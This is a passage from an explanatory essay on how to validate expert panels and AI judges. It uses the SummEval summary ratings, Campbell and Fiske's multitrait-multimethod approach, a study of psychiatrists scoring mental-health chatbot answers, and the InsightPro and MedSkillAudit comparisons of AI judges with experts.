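*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, November 2026) shows how little reliability can establish. Narayanan used SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 news summaries that 16 automatic systems wrote for the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (paid online workers) had each scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had an AI judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, score the same summaries and compared its scores with the experts' average and the crowdworkers' average.

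| | Three experts | Five crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the panel's average (coherence) | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Ceiling on its validity | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with the AI judge | 0.43–0.61 | 0.03–0.07 |
| Variation explained by which system wrote the summary | 18–34% | about 1% |

Both panels are reliable, but their averages correlated at no more than 0.07, so the two panels cannot both be good measures of the same thing.

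When both panels worked separately, the crowdworkers agreed with one another more than the experts did. If the experts are the better judges, choosing the more reliable panel would also mean choosing the wrong one. The experts scored in two rounds and could see one another's first-round scores during the second. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second, while the crowdworkers, who scored once, reached 0.49. The experts' final reliability of 0.79 partly reflects what they learned from each other's scores.

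A weak AI judge doesn't explain the gap. As Narayanan moved from the smallest version of Qwen2.5 to one 64 times larger, the judge's average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did.

The crowdworkers were not scoring at random, since one worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Summary length explains almost none of the variation in their scores. Which article was summarised explains between 11 and 16 per cent, but with 100 articles chance would produce about 6 per cent. Most of what the crowdworkers agreed on is still unknown.

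The experts' scores look more useful for comparing summarising systems. The 16 systems are unlikely to have written equally good summaries, yet the crowdworkers' scores hardly distinguish them. This evidence concerns how well the scores serve their purpose and does not depend on their reliability. Narayanan concludes only that the panels are not interchangeable, not that the experts are right.

The study covers one dataset and one family of AI judges, but Narayanan cites a precedent in machine translation, where professional translators and crowdworkers ranked the systems substantially differently. A second panel with a different background is therefore a useful test. If the two panels agree, the scores are less likely to reflect a quirk of one profession. If they disagree, researchers need other evidence to decide between them.

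### Evidence from outside the panel

The most convincing evidence is that the scores match an outcome the experts' opinions did not influence. For the Linux exam, instructors could run each student's command on a test machine and see whether it works. For research ideas, somebody could carry them out. But citations partly measure fame, and rejected telescope proposals never produce results, so researchers can check the scores only among proposals that the panel accepted.

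Researchers can also include some items whose quality they already know, such as items with planted errors, forecasts that have since failed, or programs with known bugs. These items should include hard cases as well as obvious ones.

Where no outcome is available, researchers can measure the same quality by a different method. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a continuum between them. Agreement between two experts who use the same rubric on the same text is close to the reliability end, while agreement between an expert's score and a laboratory test is close to the validity end.

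Campbell and Fiske add that valid scores must not correlate too highly with measures of other things. In a 1934 study they cite, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty and other traits. The courtesy ratings had a reliability of 0.82, but they correlated at 0.74 with the honesty ratings and at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children had probably rated how much they liked each other.

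Campbell and Fiske's test works for a panel if researchers treat each expert as a separate method, for example when experts A and B both score reports for soundness and for writing style.

| Correlation | Scores that separate the two qualities | Scores that do not |
|---|---|---|
| A's soundness with B's soundness | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A's soundness with A's style | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| A's soundness with B's style | 0.30 | 0.78 |

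A paper that reports only the correlation for soundness would give 0.80 in both cases, even though the experts in the right-hand column agree about soundness no more than they do about a general impression. Campbell and Fiske examined a large study of ratings from 1937 and found that it generally failed this test, because different raters' scores for one trait correlated less than one rater's scores for different traits. Their method is still in use, and *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* proposes an updated version because the statistical models built on it often fail to produce a solution.

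The same reasoning applies to length. Suppose two experts' scores correlate at 0.80 and each expert's scores correlate at 0.85 with the reports' word counts. Among reports of the same length, the experts' scores would then correlate at

(0.80 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.28

Adjusting the scores for length may overcorrect, because longer reports may really be better. A cleaner test is to write the same report at two lengths, give the versions to different experts and compare the scores.

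### Psychiatrists with different standards

All these methods assume that the experts are trying to measure the same quality. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel for which that assumption fails. Three psychiatrists scored 360 answers from four AI models to invented messages about mental health problems, without knowing which model had written which answer. Their rubric described five score levels for each of eight criteria, and they spent 90 minutes practising and comparing scores beforehand.

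The ICC for a single psychiatrist's scores was between 0.09 and 0.30, depending on the criterion, and even for the average of all three it was at most 0.56. Some of the largest disagreements were on the most dangerous topics. The average deviation from the panel's mean was 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts and hallucinations and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

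Agreement was lowest on whether the AI made its limits clear, with an ICC of 0.09 and a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while psychiatrist A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A scored 4.

Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha to mean that one rater scored high when the others scored low, but the positive ICC suggests that the scores rose and fell together slightly. Alpha goes below zero when raters score at very different levels and the items hardly differ, which fits a strict rater C and a lenient rater A.

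Later interviews explain the gap. C gave a high score only if the AI reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the AI did not claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, A looked first for possible harm, B asked whether the user would feel encouraged to seek help, and C emphasised users' cultural backgrounds. Psychiatrists could defend each of these views, so low agreement does not prove that anyone was careless.

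The paper calls the disagreement principled rather than measurement error. That is well supported for the criterion about limits, where C applied a clear rule, but less so elsewhere. The psychiatrists explained their approach only after scoring, and nobody scored an answer twice, so the study cannot separate steady views from random error. The paper also takes C's high scores on the two harm scales as a sign that C saw more danger. But its description of the scales makes 5 the best score, so high scores would mean that C saw the least danger.

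Averaging the scores would hide the dispute. If A gives a 4 and C gives a 2, the average of 3 represents a standard that neither holds. Because C gave nearly every answer the same score, C's objection would barely affect which answers ranked highest. But the objection would matter a great deal with a pass mark of 4, since at most 28 answers could pass by C's standard.

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they score and keeping the scores separate. Some disputes may also need a better rubric. The criterion about limits could be split into two yes-or-no questions: whether the answer states that it comes from an AI, and whether it refers the user to a professional. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both, but someone would still have to decide which of the two an AI must do, and statistics can't settle that.

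### AI judges that match the experts

Researchers often treat agreement with experts as sufficient evidence that an AI judge is valid. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 medical studies that used AI judges and found that the studies usually validated them by comparison with human ratings. The reviewers consider the validity of these judges underexamined.

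A common form of this argument is that an AI judge is fit for use if it agrees with experts as closely as they agree with each other. *InsightPro* used it to justify having GPT-6 Astra judge research ideas, since the two correlations were 0.59 and 0.57, averaged over six qualities such as importance, novelty and soundness.

The difference of 0.02 is too small to mean anything, since a single correlation of 0.57 from 72 ideas has a 95 per cent interval of 0.39 to 0.71. It is also unclear how the 0.59 was calculated. If it is the average of the judge's correlations with each expert, the comparison is fair. If it is the judge's correlation with the three experts' average score, a fourth expert as good as the others would have reached about 0.67, so the judge did worse than an expert.

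*MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system's scores with the average of two experts' scores. The system checks "skills", packages of instructions that teach AI agents to do particular tasks in medical research. Across 75 skills, its ICC with the experts' average was 0.449, while the ICC between the two experts was 0.300. But a third expert no better than those two would have an ICC of about 0.36 with their average. That is within the interval around the system's ICC (0.25 to 0.61), so the system may be no better than a third expert. Although its overall ICC was positive, its ICC on the 15 skills for academic writing was −0.57.

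Even a fair comparison would not establish validity, because a judge can share the experts' mistakes. Suppose each expert's scores have a validity of 0.5 and the experts' errors correlate at 0.43. By the formula for shared errors, the experts' scores then correlate at 0.57. If a judge has a validity of only 0.3 but its errors correlate with the experts' errors at 0.53, its scores correlate with theirs at 0.59. The judge would then match the experts slightly better than they match each other, even though it judges quality much less accurately.

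*InsightPro* had AI judges score short descriptions of ideas and detailed plans expanded from them without changing the core idea. For the best-performing method, the average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08, while the contribution score barely changed (3.22 and 3.17). *InsightPro* concludes that soundness scores depend mainly on how detailed a description is. Soundness was also the only quality on which GPT-6 Astra matched the experts less closely than the experts matched each other.

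*InsightPro* also compared systems by a measure closer to an outcome than the judges' ordinary scores. Each system read only papers older than a target paper and proposed up to ten ideas. AI judges then graded how close the best idea came to the target's contribution. *InsightPro*'s own methods led on both this test and the ordinary scores, which is some evidence that the scores are useful.

The results for the nine rival systems are less reassuring. SciAgents had the lowest average score but its ideas came closest to the later papers, while ResearchAgent had the highest average score and tied for last in closeness. Different AI models wrote the ideas for the two tests, which may explain part of the reversal. Closeness to one published paper is also a narrow measure, because a brilliant idea that nobody has published would get no credit.

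Nobody has carried out the 72 ideas, and *InsightPro* lists testing them as future work. It cites earlier research by Si and colleagues that compared assessments of ideas before and after they were implemented. A similar study of these 72 ideas could show whether the experts or the AI judge better predicted which ones worked, without relying on the correlation between their scores.
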